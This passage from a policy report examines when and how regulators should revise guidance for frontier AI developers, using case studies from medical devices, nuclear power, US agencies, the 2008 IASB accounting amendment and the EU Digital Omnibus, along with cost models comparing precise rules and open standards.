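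Stern then studied how approval times changed when the FDA published guidance on how it would evaluate particular devices. Four documents, published between 2008 and 2010, covered nine product categories. For stents that release a drug into the artery, average approval time fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Approvals might have become faster anyway as the devices became familiar, and the FDA may have chosen popular devices for guidance. To partly account for both possibilities, Stern matched each application to two similar ones in categories that never got guidance. On this comparison, guidance cut approval time by 6.1 months, or 41%.

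The result rests on 15 applications submitted after guidance came out, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Stern also measured the speed of approval rather than investment, and studied the first publication of guidance rather than a revision. But the study shows that explaining a requirement can be worth a lot to companies without making it any easier to meet. It also fits the argument of Deckenbrunnen and colleagues that regulators should learn before they set detailed requirements. The FDA published its guidance on drug-releasing stents only after it had received applications for five of them, so the early applicants bore the burden of the agency's learning.

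When regulators clarify a vague clause, developers learn what it requires but are also reminded that the guidance can change. I expect the benefit to outweigh the harm if the revision confirms how most developers already read the clause, because their earlier work keeps its value.

### The dispute over nuclear construction costs

American nuclear power in the 1970s is the usual cautionary example of changing requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations and its technical guidance, issued as "regulatory guides", multiplied while utilities were building their plants. A utility could pour concrete to meet one version and then have to rework it to meet the next. The commission's backfit rule is meant to limit this problem.

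The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) examined 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Adjusted for inflation and including financing, costs rose from about $700 per kilowatt of capacity for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Roughly three quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land, and the rest from financing and rising prices during construction.

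The analysis partly separates the effect of strict requirements from the effect of changing ones. The agency used the construction start date as a proxy for the requirements in place when construction began, because the number of regulations predicted costs no better than the start date did. Other things being equal, costs before financing rose about 9% for each year later that construction started. At that rate, costs would double in eight years. They actually rose almost fourfold, from $623 to $2,346 per kilowatt, so stricter starting requirements could account for roughly half of the proportional rise. This estimate is uncertain because the start date also reflects the industry's growing experience and anything else that changed steadily over time.

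The effect of changes during construction is harder to isolate. Plants that took 1% longer to build cost about 1.2% more, before financing. A longer project gives the regulator more time to change the requirements, but it also leaves more time for design changes, idle workers and poor morale. The Energy Information Administration said it could not separate the effects of regulatory changes from those of bad management with the data it had. Management mattered, because utilities that ran their own construction had costs about 35% lower than those that hired outside managers.

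Commentators still disagree about how much to blame regulation for the rise in nuclear construction costs. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, says the best-documented cause was applying new safety requirements to plants already under construction. Contemporary accounts also blamed other causes. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the industry until 1975, cited changes in regulatory procedure and new standards in its review of 1973, but also late equipment, scarce skilled labour and falling productivity. *Cost escalation in nuclear power*, a Caltech study, traced increases before 1970 partly to bottlenecks among builders and suppliers. Changes during construction very likely raised costs substantially, but their precise share of the increase is uncertain.

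The nuclear record also fits poorly with the theory of waiting. Utilities that began building in 1968–69 expected to pay $361 per kilowatt and ended up paying $1,062. Those that began in 1974–75 expected $615 and paid $2,346. Their forecasts had become worse, even after years of watching requirements change. These companies went ahead and paid for the revisions rather than holding back in anticipation of them. However, the sample excludes abandoned plants, so it misses the companies that gave up.

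AI developers are less exposed to this kind of loss. The plants took 8 to 11 years to build, while a developer trains a model in months and can often finish before a revision applies. Rewriting a test is also much cheaper than tearing out pipework. The closest parallel to the plants is probably physical security for model weights, which takes longer to install and is harder to alter afterwards.

### Whether the money matters to AI developers

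There seem to be no published figures from 2025 or 2026 on what frontier developers spend on compliance, or on how that spending responds to expected revisions. The available numbers are estimates. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two of them, that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems or add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a paper from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. For a model that costs $500 million to develop, 17% would be $85 million, while €400,000 would be about 0.1% of the development cost. These estimates are too far apart to be useful for judging what frontier developers spend on compliance.

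American estimates are no better. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" and instead asks chatbots to estimate costs as if they were compliance officers. The chatbots predicted much higher costs than the official figures, but the difference may reflect how chatbots make estimates more than what compliance would cost. The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document written by a chatbot, estimates that complying with New York's law would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or little more than the work of one full-time employee.

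Even a generous estimate looks small compared with the cost of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The $40 million in the worked example would be 2% of a $2 billion programme. The developer gains only $7 million by waiting, which hardly seems enough to determine whether it waits.

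Delaying a release could easily cost a developer more than it gains by putting off its tests. Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in its first year, or about $14 million a day. Even a one-day delay would outweigh that gain. If a revision forced the developer to spend twelve weeks rebuilding tests before release, it would put more than $1 billion of revenue at risk, though some of that would only be delayed. The device makers Stern studied faced a milder version of this problem. She estimated that a 7.2-month delay added up to about 7% of the cost of bringing a device to market, counting only the capital it tied up. AI models have much shorter commercial lives than pacemakers, so each month of delay probably matters more.

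AI developers need no approval to release a model, so a company facing a late revision can release on schedule with its old tests, update the documents and promise to do the rest later. The main danger of a badly timed revision may therefore be rushed testing and compliance on paper only, rather than postponed spending. *Red Teaming AI Policy* makes the related argument that high compliance costs and heavy penalties together encourage companies to satisfy the letter of the Act while avoiding as much of its substance as they can.

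Enforcement also affects the financial advantage of waiting. A company with annual turnover of $10 billion faces a maximum EU fine of $300 million. If going without the tests for a year raised its chance of that fine by about 2.4 percentage points, the $7 million advantage of waiting would disappear. In California, eliminating that advantage would take seven penalties of $1 million each, all certain to be imposed.

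The money still matters in some cases. A safety team has to request its budget from managers who may know that a revision is coming, and $40 million is a large request for a team even if it is small for the company. Engineers who can build good tests for dangerous capabilities are also scarce, so a wasted project loses their time as well as the money. A company that has only just crossed a compute threshold has less revenue to cover the cost. Stern found that the share of firms short of money was 25% to 52% smaller among the pioneers in new device markets than among the companies that followed them.

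Developers are therefore most likely to hold back on work that only one regulator wants, that the regulator rarely checks, and that isn't needed to release a model. A specialised evaluation contract written around a single clause of the EU Code fits that description fairly well. Security for model weights mostly doesn't, because developers have their own reasons to prevent theft.

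## Deciding whether a request for revision deserves one

If the prospect of revision makes developers hold back some of their work, reopening guidance always does some harm, even when there is a good reason for it. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell which requests justify that harm. Judging by older industries, many requests will come from the companies that have to comply.

### Who asks for revisions

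*Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) traced revisions to 183 regulations from three American agencies (the EPA, OSHA and the FCC), using records that went back to the mid-1970s. The agencies revised 73% of the regulations at least once and issued 462 revisions in all, about 2.5 for every original. Fewer than 1% of the revisions came from the formal reviews that presidents and Congress have ordered.

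Only about a third of the revisions went through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers them before issuing the final text. For another quarter, the agency gave affected parties another way to respond, such as objecting after publication.

The researchers used the agency's own explanation of each revision to identify who had prompted it. Most often the agency mentioned no outside source. The next most common sources were letters and other informal approaches from interest groups, and formal petitions. These explanations probably understate outside pressure, since an agency has reasons to present a revision as its own idea. Courts prompted few revisions, but these included some of the most important. At OSHA, revisions did not visibly increase in the two years after a change of president.

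Wagner and colleagues studied only binding regulations, so their figures don't show how often agencies revise guidance. But one of their four programmes looks a lot like AI safety guidance. In it, the EPA requires manufacturers to test certain chemicals and specifies the methods. The companies are well organised, the methods are highly technical and few outsiders follow the details. The EPA revised all 21 of these test regulations. Nearly three quarters of the revisions recorded agreements the agency had already negotiated with manufacturers. Three quarters extended a deadline, usually by about a year, though repeated extensions sometimes added up to five or six years.

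The EPA often published these changes a year or more after agreeing to them, and printed only the new wording. In one notice, the agency announced that it had approved a single six-hour exposure in a test on mice, but did not say what the test had required before or why it had changed the requirement.

The FCC worked more openly. It heard from parties with different interests before 63% of its revisions, and it usually explained what it was changing. Wagner and colleagues suspect this is because broadcasters on opposing sides watch the FCC closely. AI developers are rivals too, but they probably want similar things from a testing requirement, so the AI Office can't count on one developer to expose a favour done for another when both would benefit.

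### A correction that created a duty

In 1989 OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in its safety requirements for lift-slab construction, in which builders cast floors on the ground and then raise them into place. It called the original word a technical error, because it never uses "should" in regulations, and skipped public comment. The correction seems to have turned advice into a legal requirement. OSHA may well have meant to write "shall" originally, but a builder who read the original text could not have known that.

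The same swap would matter in the Commission's guidelines or the Code of Practice, even though neither formally binds developers.

Wagner and colleagues propose judging a revision by how the agency made it. In a good revision, everyone with a stake gets a real chance to scrutinise the change, though not always through full notice and comment. In a bad one, the agency makes a substantive change without seeking sceptical views. They call a revision "ugly" when the agency agrees it privately with regulated companies, announces it late and barely explains it, and they put some of the EPA's chemical test revisions in this group. When a change looks trivial, they suggest that a small team of agency staff, including a lawyer, should confirm that it is.

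They considered judging revisions by their content but rejected the idea. A revision that loosens a requirement may be a favour to industry or a sensible response to new information. An agency that adopts a proposal it once rejected may have given in to persistence or learned from experience that the proposal was right.

This is a useful test of fairness, but a revision can pass it and still be a mistake. Developers have to pay to comply either way, so a regulator also has to ask whether the reason for the revision is good enough.

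### Sorting requests by their reason

A regulator can sort requests into five groups and ask for different proof for each group. The scheme below adapts the groups that Wagner and colleagues use to describe past revisions. No regulator seems to have tested it in this form.

| Reason for the request | Proof to ask for | Whom to hear | When to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | Drafts or calculations that show what the regulator meant | Someone outside the drafting team, plus developers if the fix changes what any of them must do | The text matches what the regulator meant, and the requester simply dislikes it |
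| Unclear wording | Two reasonable readings that lead to different conduct | Developers that have built to each reading | Nearly everyone already reads the clause the same way |
| New evidence | Data on how the requirement works in practice, in a form that outsiders can check | Other developers, independent evaluators, groups that speak for people at risk | The regulator has already rejected the argument and nothing has happened since to support it |
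| Changed capability | Results from several developers' models | Evaluators and developers, including smaller ones | The problem affects one model, or the request removes a useful test without replacing it |
| Changed political preference | A public decision by someone with the authority to make it | Everyone, through full notice and comment | The statute doesn't allow the change, or the requester disguises it as a technical one |

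A regulator should fix real errors quickly, but first check whether the fix changes anyone's duties. Suppose the Commission's annex on counting compute contained a formula that was wrong by a factor of two. Correcting it could push a model over the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission would still have to correct the formula, but it should talk to the developers near the threshold first.

Clarifications can hide changes in the same way. In 2006 the EPA made several clarifications to a regulation on hydrochloric acid production, including a more precise definition of "equipment". In the same document, it deleted wording that had accidentally exempted some acid leaks from all federal regulation. The deletion may have been right, but it gave plant owners new work, so it was more than a clarification. The EPA invited comments and received two, both from industry. An AI regulator that wants to hear from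 independent evaluators will probably have to approach them directly.

Good evidence for a revision can build up in the regulator's own files. By 2010, the American mine safety agency had granted 52 exceptions to let mines use a type of high-voltage machine that its standards did not allow, and it used that experience to write criteria for the machines. If several developers ask the AI Office to accept the same alternative test, and the test works, the guidance is probably too narrow. When a developer repeats an old argument, the regulator can usefully ask what has happened since it rejected that argument.

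Changes in model capability are the reason for revision most specific to AI. Once every new model scores close to the maximum on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, developers can fairly ask the regulator to stop requiring it, but the regulator should replace it with a harder test because the scores rose as models came to know more. Relaxing a requirement makes more sense when the danger has shrunk. American fisheries officials relaxed limits on catching swordfish once the population had recovered. An AI regulator might similarly stop requiring a cyber test built around weaknesses that software companies have since patched.

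Political preferences are a legitimate reason to revise guidance, because new leaders may reasonably weigh costs and risks differently. Wagner and colleagues argue that an agency should never use procedural shortcuts for such a change. But political preferences are often mixed with factual reasons for revision. In 1970 the FCC restricted the big television networks' ownership of syndicated programmes. The spread of cable and satellite television later weakened the factual case for the restriction, while economists' growing tolerance of concentrated markets weakened the political case. In 1992 a court overturned the FCC's attempt at a compromise, and a year later the FCC removed nearly all of the restriction.

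When a request combines different kinds of reasons, the regulator should split it and judge each part. If the regulator can't split the request, it should hold the whole request to the strictest requirements that apply to any part. Urgent changes after an incident need a faster process, but they should eventually meet the same standard of proof.

### The accounting change of October 2008

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the standards that listed companies in the EU use for their accounts. One of them, IAS 39, made banks value the assets they held for trading at current market prices, so a fall in prices immediately reduced reported profits. As prices collapsed in autumn 2008, EU leaders complained that American banks had an advantage. American standards let banks move such assets into other categories in rare circumstances, and some could then be reported at values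 that did not follow the market.

The EU's finance ministers called for equal treatment on 7 October, and the IASB issued an amendment on 13 October. According to a KPMG account in The Philippine Star, *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008), the board completed the amendment in about a week, without a consultation draft. The board's trustees had allowed it to suspend its normal procedure. On 15 October, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1004/2008* (2008) made the amendment part of EU law.

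Part of the request rested on a fact anyone could check, which was that American standards allowed these moves. The IASB's *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008) gave this as a reason for the change and cited the market turmoil as a possible example of "rare circumstances". But the ministers also wanted the change to cover the third quarter, which had already ended, and the board backdated the amendment to 1 July. A bank could therefore see in October which assets had lost value since July, and move them out of the trading category as of a date before the loss. The comparison with American standards did not by itself justify letting banks use hindsight. The Commission, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione (2008), praised the amendment for fully meeting the ministers' objectives.

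Of 219 European banks that used the international standards, about a third took extensive advantage of the amendment in their 2008 accounts. They moved an average of 3.9% of total assets, or 131% of the book value of equity. This let them avoid substantial losses and report significantly higher profitability and equity. Readers of the accounts could no longer easily compare a bank that had moved its assets with one that hadn't, even if, as defenders of such changes argue, prices in a panic understate what assets are worth.

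The haste also left the amendment's effective date unclear. IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008) reports that the board had to issue an updated version on 27 November. Banks could backdate reclassifications they made before 1 November, but later ones took effect only from the day they were made.

The episode's effect on the board's standing is harder to judge, and nobody seems to have measured it. The trade magazine The Accountant reported wide support for the amendment within the profession and said the political pressure had eased for the moment. But Forvis Mazars' *IFRS newsletter* (2008) noted that the Commission, apparently encouraged by the board's speed, sent the board a list of further topics to resolve before the end of the year. The Accountant's *IFRS users could have a new financial instruments classification* reported that European politicians kept up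 the pressure in 2009 and that the board split its wider review of IAS 39 to finish one part sooner.

According to The Accountant's *Fears for the International Accounting*, accountants thought the board would lose its credibility as an independent body if it gave in to the EU. But if it insisted on its usual procedure, they thought the EU might write its own version of the standards. The first concession didn't end the pressure and may have invited more, although a worsening financial crisis would probably have produced new demands anyway.

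The IASB could have let banks move assets from October onwards and refused to backdate the change. That would have met the checkable part of the complaint without letting banks choose in hindsight, though the ministers might not have accepted it. An AI regulator under similar pressure should refuse to apply relaxed guidance to test results that developers already have. Otherwise a developer could see its results and then choose the version of the guidance that suits those results. Refusing will be harder for the AI Office than for the IASB, because the office is part of the Commission.

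### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI also followed heavy lobbying, but it changed the AI Act itself, not guidance, and went through the full legislative process. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. These systems are either intended for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and border control, or are safety components of products such as medical devices. The adopted text postpones the duties for sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

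Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Omnibus made one change that concerns frontier developers, which was to remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act. According to the recitals, such approval is unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect.

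In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission argued for delay because companies lacked the tools to comply. It explained that harmonised standards and guidance were missing, that governments had been slow to designate the authorities and assessment bodies the Act relies on, and that keeping the original dates would raise compliance costs. The Commission cited a call for evidence that drew 513 responses, an earlier round of consultations that drew 718, and a survey of 106 small and medium-sized firms.

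DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says that the industry association had led calls to simplify the AI Act since early 2025.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, sets out the objections. Campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for new dates. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Smaller firms mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

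The Commission also skipped a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no real options to compare. That argument is weak because the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it can choose between policy options, and here it could at least have chosen a delay of a different length or put more effort into guidance.

Under the scheme above, the delay counts as a response to new evidence, and the evidence was good because anyone could check that the standards did not exist. Other parts of the package had less support. The AI Act required companies to make sure their staff understood AI well enough, and the Commission proposed to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to promote such knowledge. It called the companies' duty "unspecified", but unclear wording is a reason to clarify a duty, not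 to remove it. The missing standards for high-risk systems were unrelated to this duty. Yet the Commission expected this change to save companies about €223 million a year, more than half of the package's estimated maximum of €429.5 million. The delay was expected to save between €68 million and €204 million. Parliament and the Council kept a softer duty on companies in the final text.

Parliament and the Council also rejected the Commission's mechanism for the delay and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had wanted the duties to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies would not know when their duties would start.

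The Commission's version would have dealt with the missing standards more directly but left the date uncertain. Fixed dates are probably better for companies that have to decide when to spend money, but they will arrive whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have a strong argument for a second delay.

The delay mainly saves money for companies that had not yet paid to prepare for August 2026. A firm that had already paid for new documentation and testing can't get that money back, while its competitors can sell similar systems without those costs for another 16 months. There seem to be no published figures on firms that had already prepared.

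Under the AI Act's legacy clause, high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company lawfully sells one unit in time, later units of the same type are exempt too. The delay therefore gives unprepared companies more time to qualify for the exemption, and a reason to launch systems before the deadline.

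Firms that prepared early will still need much of that work for new designs. But if the final standards differ from what they guessed, they will have to redo some of it and may wait next time.

### When pressure carries real information

One objection is that a regulator that distrusts pressure will miss what companies know. Companies are often the first to discover that a requirement doesn't work, and lobbyists for the Omnibus were right that the standards were late. Wagner and colleagues point out that responding to complaints can be efficient, because it lets an agency concentrate on the regulations that cause problems. The objection is even stronger for AI, where developers hold most of the test results.

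Strong pressure for a revision is weak evidence that a complaint is justified, because companies have a reason to complain about any expensive requirement. Suppose a quarter of the requirements in some guidance are faulty, and developers complain about 90% of the faulty ones and 60% of the sound ones. A complaint then raises the chance that a requirement is faulty from 25% to only 33%. Suppose the regulator also asks for test data that outsiders can check, and developers can supply convincing data against 80% of the faulty requirements but only 10% of the sound ones. A request with such data raises the chance to 73%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator should look into most complaints and act only on those backed by such data.

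Asking for proof can't make up for the requests that nobody makes. Companies seldom tell a regulator that a requirement has become too weak, and the people it protects may not know it exists. In a preliminary analysis, Wagner and colleagues found that a high share of the EPA's changes to its chemical test regulations loosened requirements or extended deadlines, as did a majority of OSHA's changes. They had not yet checked how accurately they had classified the changes, and some of the loosening may have been justified. Still, a regulator that only responds to requests will probably weaken its requirements over time.

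Wagner and colleagues doubt that agencies should formally review all their regulations, because full reviews are expensive and agencies already fix many of the problems that companies raise. They would rather focus on areas where the public has little voice. Christopher Walker, who reviewed their study for Jotwell, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that formal review matters even more if interest groups distort informal revision, and that if they don't, it should cost very little for agencies that already revise well.

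Walker's argument is stronger for AI than for American regulation as a whole, because the AI Office has two main documents to review, while the EPA has hundreds of regulations. The AI Office could also start without a full review. Whenever a developer asks it to relax a requirement, it could ask independent evaluators whether any related requirement has become too weak.

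## Choosing between precise rules and open standards

When a regulator changes a requirement, it has to decide how precisely to word the new version. It can fix the content in advance with a precise rule, such as a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or settle the content case by case under an open standard, such as a duty to take "appropriate" security measures. Exact numbers tend to go out of date sooner than words like "appropriate", so this choice also affects how soon the regulator will have to revise the text again.

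### What precision costs

In 1959 American aviation regulators barred pilots from commercial flights once they turned 60. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), compared this limit with two alternatives. One would bar any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The other would use tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

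Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds many pilots who could fly safely. The "unreasonable risk" wording sounds closer to what the regulator wants, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use. Diver judges rules by their transparency (whether readers agree on the meaning), congruence (whether the rule produces the results the regulator wanted) and accessibility (how easily people can apply it). Improving one usually makes another worse. For example, exempting "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit would bring back the vagueness that the limit avoided.

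A precise rule usually takes more work to write, because the regulator has to study its likely effects and get agreement on exactly where to draw the line. An open standard takes more work to apply, because everyone has to work out what it requires and then argue about it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this as a difference in timing, since the regulator decides the content of a rule before anyone acts and the content of a standard afterwards. The work of writing is done once, but the work of applying is repeated with every use, so a precise rule makes more sense the more often people will use it.

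Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Diver's tables are as much a rule as the age limit, only more complicated. When developers complain that a threshold is crude, the regulator may therefore need a more detailed rule rather than an open standard.

Diver based his article partly on a report for ACUS, the American advisory body that later commissioned Parrillo's interviews. ACUS has generally favoured precision, but Diver concluded that the right degree of precision varies from rule to rule. He expected more precise wording where violations are easy to hide. This applies to AI, because a developer can easily hide that it cut a test short. He also expected more precise wording where an agency handles many disputes or has a large, scattered inspection staff, but neither is true of the AI Office.

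Texts that many people have to agree on tend to be vague, because people can accept the word "reasonable" without agreeing on what is reasonable. This may help explain some of the open wording in the Code of Practice, which drew on input from developers, academics and campaign groups.

### Counting the rewrites

The comparison changes if the regulator expects to rewrite the rule. The formula below is this report's own extension of Diver's and Kaplow's reasoning to that case.

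Suppose a precise rule costs *P*ᵣ to write, the regulator later rewrites it *k* times at the same cost, and each application costs *a*ᵣ. An open standard costs *P*ₛ to write and *a*ₛ each time someone applies it. Over *n* applications, the precise rule costs (1 + *k*)*P*ᵣ + *na*ᵣ and the open standard costs *P*ₛ + *na*ₛ. The precise rule is cheaper when

*n* > ((1 + *k*)*P*ᵣ − *P*ₛ) / (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ)

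In a hypothetical example, developers must apply a testing requirement once for each model they release. A precise version of the requirement costs $2 million to write and $50,000 per release to apply, while an open version costs $500,000 to write and $150,000 per release to apply. If neither is rewritten, their total costs are equal at 15 releases. Rewriting only the precise version, at $2 million each time, raises the break-even to 35 releases after one rewrite and 95 after four.

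Five developers that each release three models a year would reach 30 releases in two years. At that number, the precise rule is cheaper than the open standard only if the regulator never rewrites it.

With one rewrite, the result is close enough to depend on the assumptions. Diver points out that a precise text can save work later because it leaves fewer questions open. If the regulator had to issue two clarifications of the open standard at $0.5 million each, the break-even with one rewrite would fall from 35 releases to 25, and the precise rule would be cheaper again. If there were no clarifications but each rewrite also cost developers a total of $5 million in repeated work, the break-even would rise to 85. The open standard might also become cheaper to apply if the regulator published its earlier decisions, because developers could copy what it had already accepted.

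The formula leaves out the harm from getting the requirement wrong. A dangerous model might pass an outdated precise test, or a developer under an open standard might run a weak test and call it "appropriate". The harm from either mistake could far exceed the cost of drafting and paperwork. The formula is therefore most useful when both versions would protect the public about equally well.

Requirements in the same document also differ in how often companies have to apply them. Many companies have to work out whether their model counts as general-purpose, and the European Commission chose a compute threshold partly because it wanted conditions that are "simple to check" for all of them. Such a threshold can be worthwhile even if the Commission has to rewrite it several times. An open standard is a better fit for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because only a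 few companies have to work out how to do this and the right method is still changing. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents can be exact because progress in AI gives the regulator little reason to rewrite them.

### When precise rules give less certainty

Diver and Kaplow mostly treat precise rules as more predictable. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that this holds when the regulated activity is simple and stable and involves little money. When the activity is complex and changing and large economic interests are at stake, he expected principles to give more certainty than precise rules. He thought a binding principle combined with non-binding rules would give even more certainty.

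Companies with a lot to gain look for gaps between precise rules. The regulator closes each gap with another rule, and eventually nobody can predict how all the rules will apply together. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, a law review article, similarly argues that beyond some level, more complexity makes the law less certain.

A precise rule that required tests for "each new model" could leave a gap, because a developer could retrain a model heavily and call the result an update. The Commission's guidelines leave less room for this. They treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, and the provider has to keep assessing that model's risks for as long as it develops or offers the model.

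The evidence for Braithwaite's argument comes largely from nursing homes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found that regulators did not necessarily enforce precise rules more consistently than vague standards. They describe a "reliability paradox", in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less reliable. A regulator might replace a vague duty with twenty precise ones, each easy to check. But inspectors don't have time to check all twenty, so the result depends on which ones they choose.

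Australia replaced hundreds of detailed nursing home rules with broad principles. According to the Star Tribune's review of Philip Howard's book *The Rule of Nobody*, an old rule might have required 80 square feet per resident, while the new principles called for a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' "privacy and dignity". The review reports that the homes improved measurably. But the reform followed a series of scandals, which probably made owners and officials pay more attention anyway, so the new wording may explain only part of the improvement.

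Frontier AI fits Braithwaite's conditions well, since it is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money. The finding about inspectors applies less well, because a single office supervises a handful of developers in the EU, so inspectors in different places are unlikely to disagree much. But a small office could still have too many precise requirements to check, and developers would then have to guess which ones it prioritizes.

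### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this debate to frontier AI. They recommend that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. They think regulation should probably rely more on precise rules over time. They don't propose uniform precision, and they accept that some requirements could be precise from the start.

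Their advice depends on the assumptions that people still understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also depends on a regulator finding it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach may be better.

Under the break-even formula, moving in this direction makes sense if knowledge improves. Once several developers have used a test and found that it works, the regulator can copy it into guidance at a lower cost and with less risk of having to rewrite the guidance later. But if capabilities keep changing as fast as tests improve, the expected number of rewrites won't fall, and some requirements should stay open for a long time.

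Close oversight is the hardest part of the proposal to provide. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Under those conditions, without close oversight, each developer can decide for itself what a principle means. California is already near that situation under SB 53. The AI Office is better placed to provide oversight, but only if it has enough staff to examine what developers send it.

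Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. This is least plausible for a company that has only just crossed a compute threshold. Such a company might benefit more from a precise rule, even one that fits badly.

### What vagueness costs

A vague requirement gives the regulator discretion over whom to pursue. If a developer must take "appropriate" security measures, the AI Office can accept certain measures one year and reject the same measures the next without changing its guidance. The practical requirements of an open standard can therefore keep changing while its text stays the same, leaving outsiders with no old and new versions to compare.

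An open standard can lead to uneven treatment even when officials favour no one. Two developers with the same safeguards may get different answers from the regulator because they present those safeguards differently or deal with different officials. If the answers are private, neither developer can easily prove that this happened.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that vague terms can also leave companies unsure whether a law covers them, so they may overcomply out of caution or fail to comply without realising it. This uncertainty also harms the public through weaker protection, more expensive enforcement and more lawsuits.

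The same paper describes a dispute over the words "small electric motor" in an American energy statute. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not "small". The department won in 2011 under a doctrine that made courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine, so an American agency now takes a bigger risk when it defines a vague term without explicit permission from Congress. In the EU, a developer could similarly ask the courts what "adequate" cybersecurity means.

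Diver suggests a way to measure these problems, although he considers it expensive. The regulator asks a sample of readers to apply the draft text to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with each other indicates transparency, their agreement with the regulator indicates congruence, and the time they take indicates accessibility. For AI guidance, the sample could be small. The AI Office could send ten cases to the safety team at each signatory of the Code and to a few independent evaluators. If most agreed with each other but not with the Office, the wording would be clear but would require the wrong thing. If they disagreed with each other, the Office would need to define the disputed term or add examples.

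### Writing the text in layers

A regulator can make some parts of a document more precise than others. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches* (2018), a research paper for the UK government, found little systematic evidence comparing the two approaches, and found that regulators rarely use either in pure form. For example, they may combine a goal with non-binding guidelines and a "safe harbour", which protects companies that follow a described method.

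Legislators and regulators already divide AI requirements in a similar way. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues distinguish three levels: the general duties in the AI Act, the texts that explain those duties for particular technologies, and the software requirements and tests that engineers use. People can learn and make changes at each level.

A regulator can apply the same idea within its guidance by separating the parts that need revising at different rates. It would state the duty in words that should last for years, describe the method in a second part, and put the numbers in an annex that it can revise without changing the rest. For a test of biological risk, the layers might look like this.

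| Layer | Example | Reason to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Before release, find out how much the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon | The law changes, or the danger itself does |
| Method | Compare people who use the model with people who use only a search engine, and have an independent evaluator check the results | Evidence that the comparison misses real dangers or finds false ones |
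| Parameter annex | Number of participants, time allowed, score that requires stronger safeguards | New data show that a number no longer fits |

Layers help because most changes then affect only a small part of the text. Suppose an annex change costs $0.2 million, a tenth of the cost of a full rewrite. If the other figures stay the same, the precise rule would become cheaper than the open standard at these numbers of releases.

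| Number of changes | Full rewrite each time | Annex change each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 35 | 17 |
| 2 | 55 | 19 |
| 4 | 95 | 23 |

At 30 releases, the precise rule would still be cheaper with up to seven annex changes. Drafting the text in layers might cost more at first, but an extra $0.3 million would raise each figure by only three releases.

These savings go to the regulator, and an annex change can still mean a lot of work for developers. They may only need to recheck old results against a new passing score, but they may need months to build a new set of test tasks. The regulator should therefore use the annex only for changes that developers can meet by running or scoring their existing tests differently. It can also put new test tasks in the annex if it supplies them, because developers would only have to run them. Otherwise, it should treat new tasks as a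 change of method and use a slower procedure.

A number can also determine which companies have to comply. If an annex change would bring new companies under a duty, it is closer in effect to a new duty, even if the edit is short.

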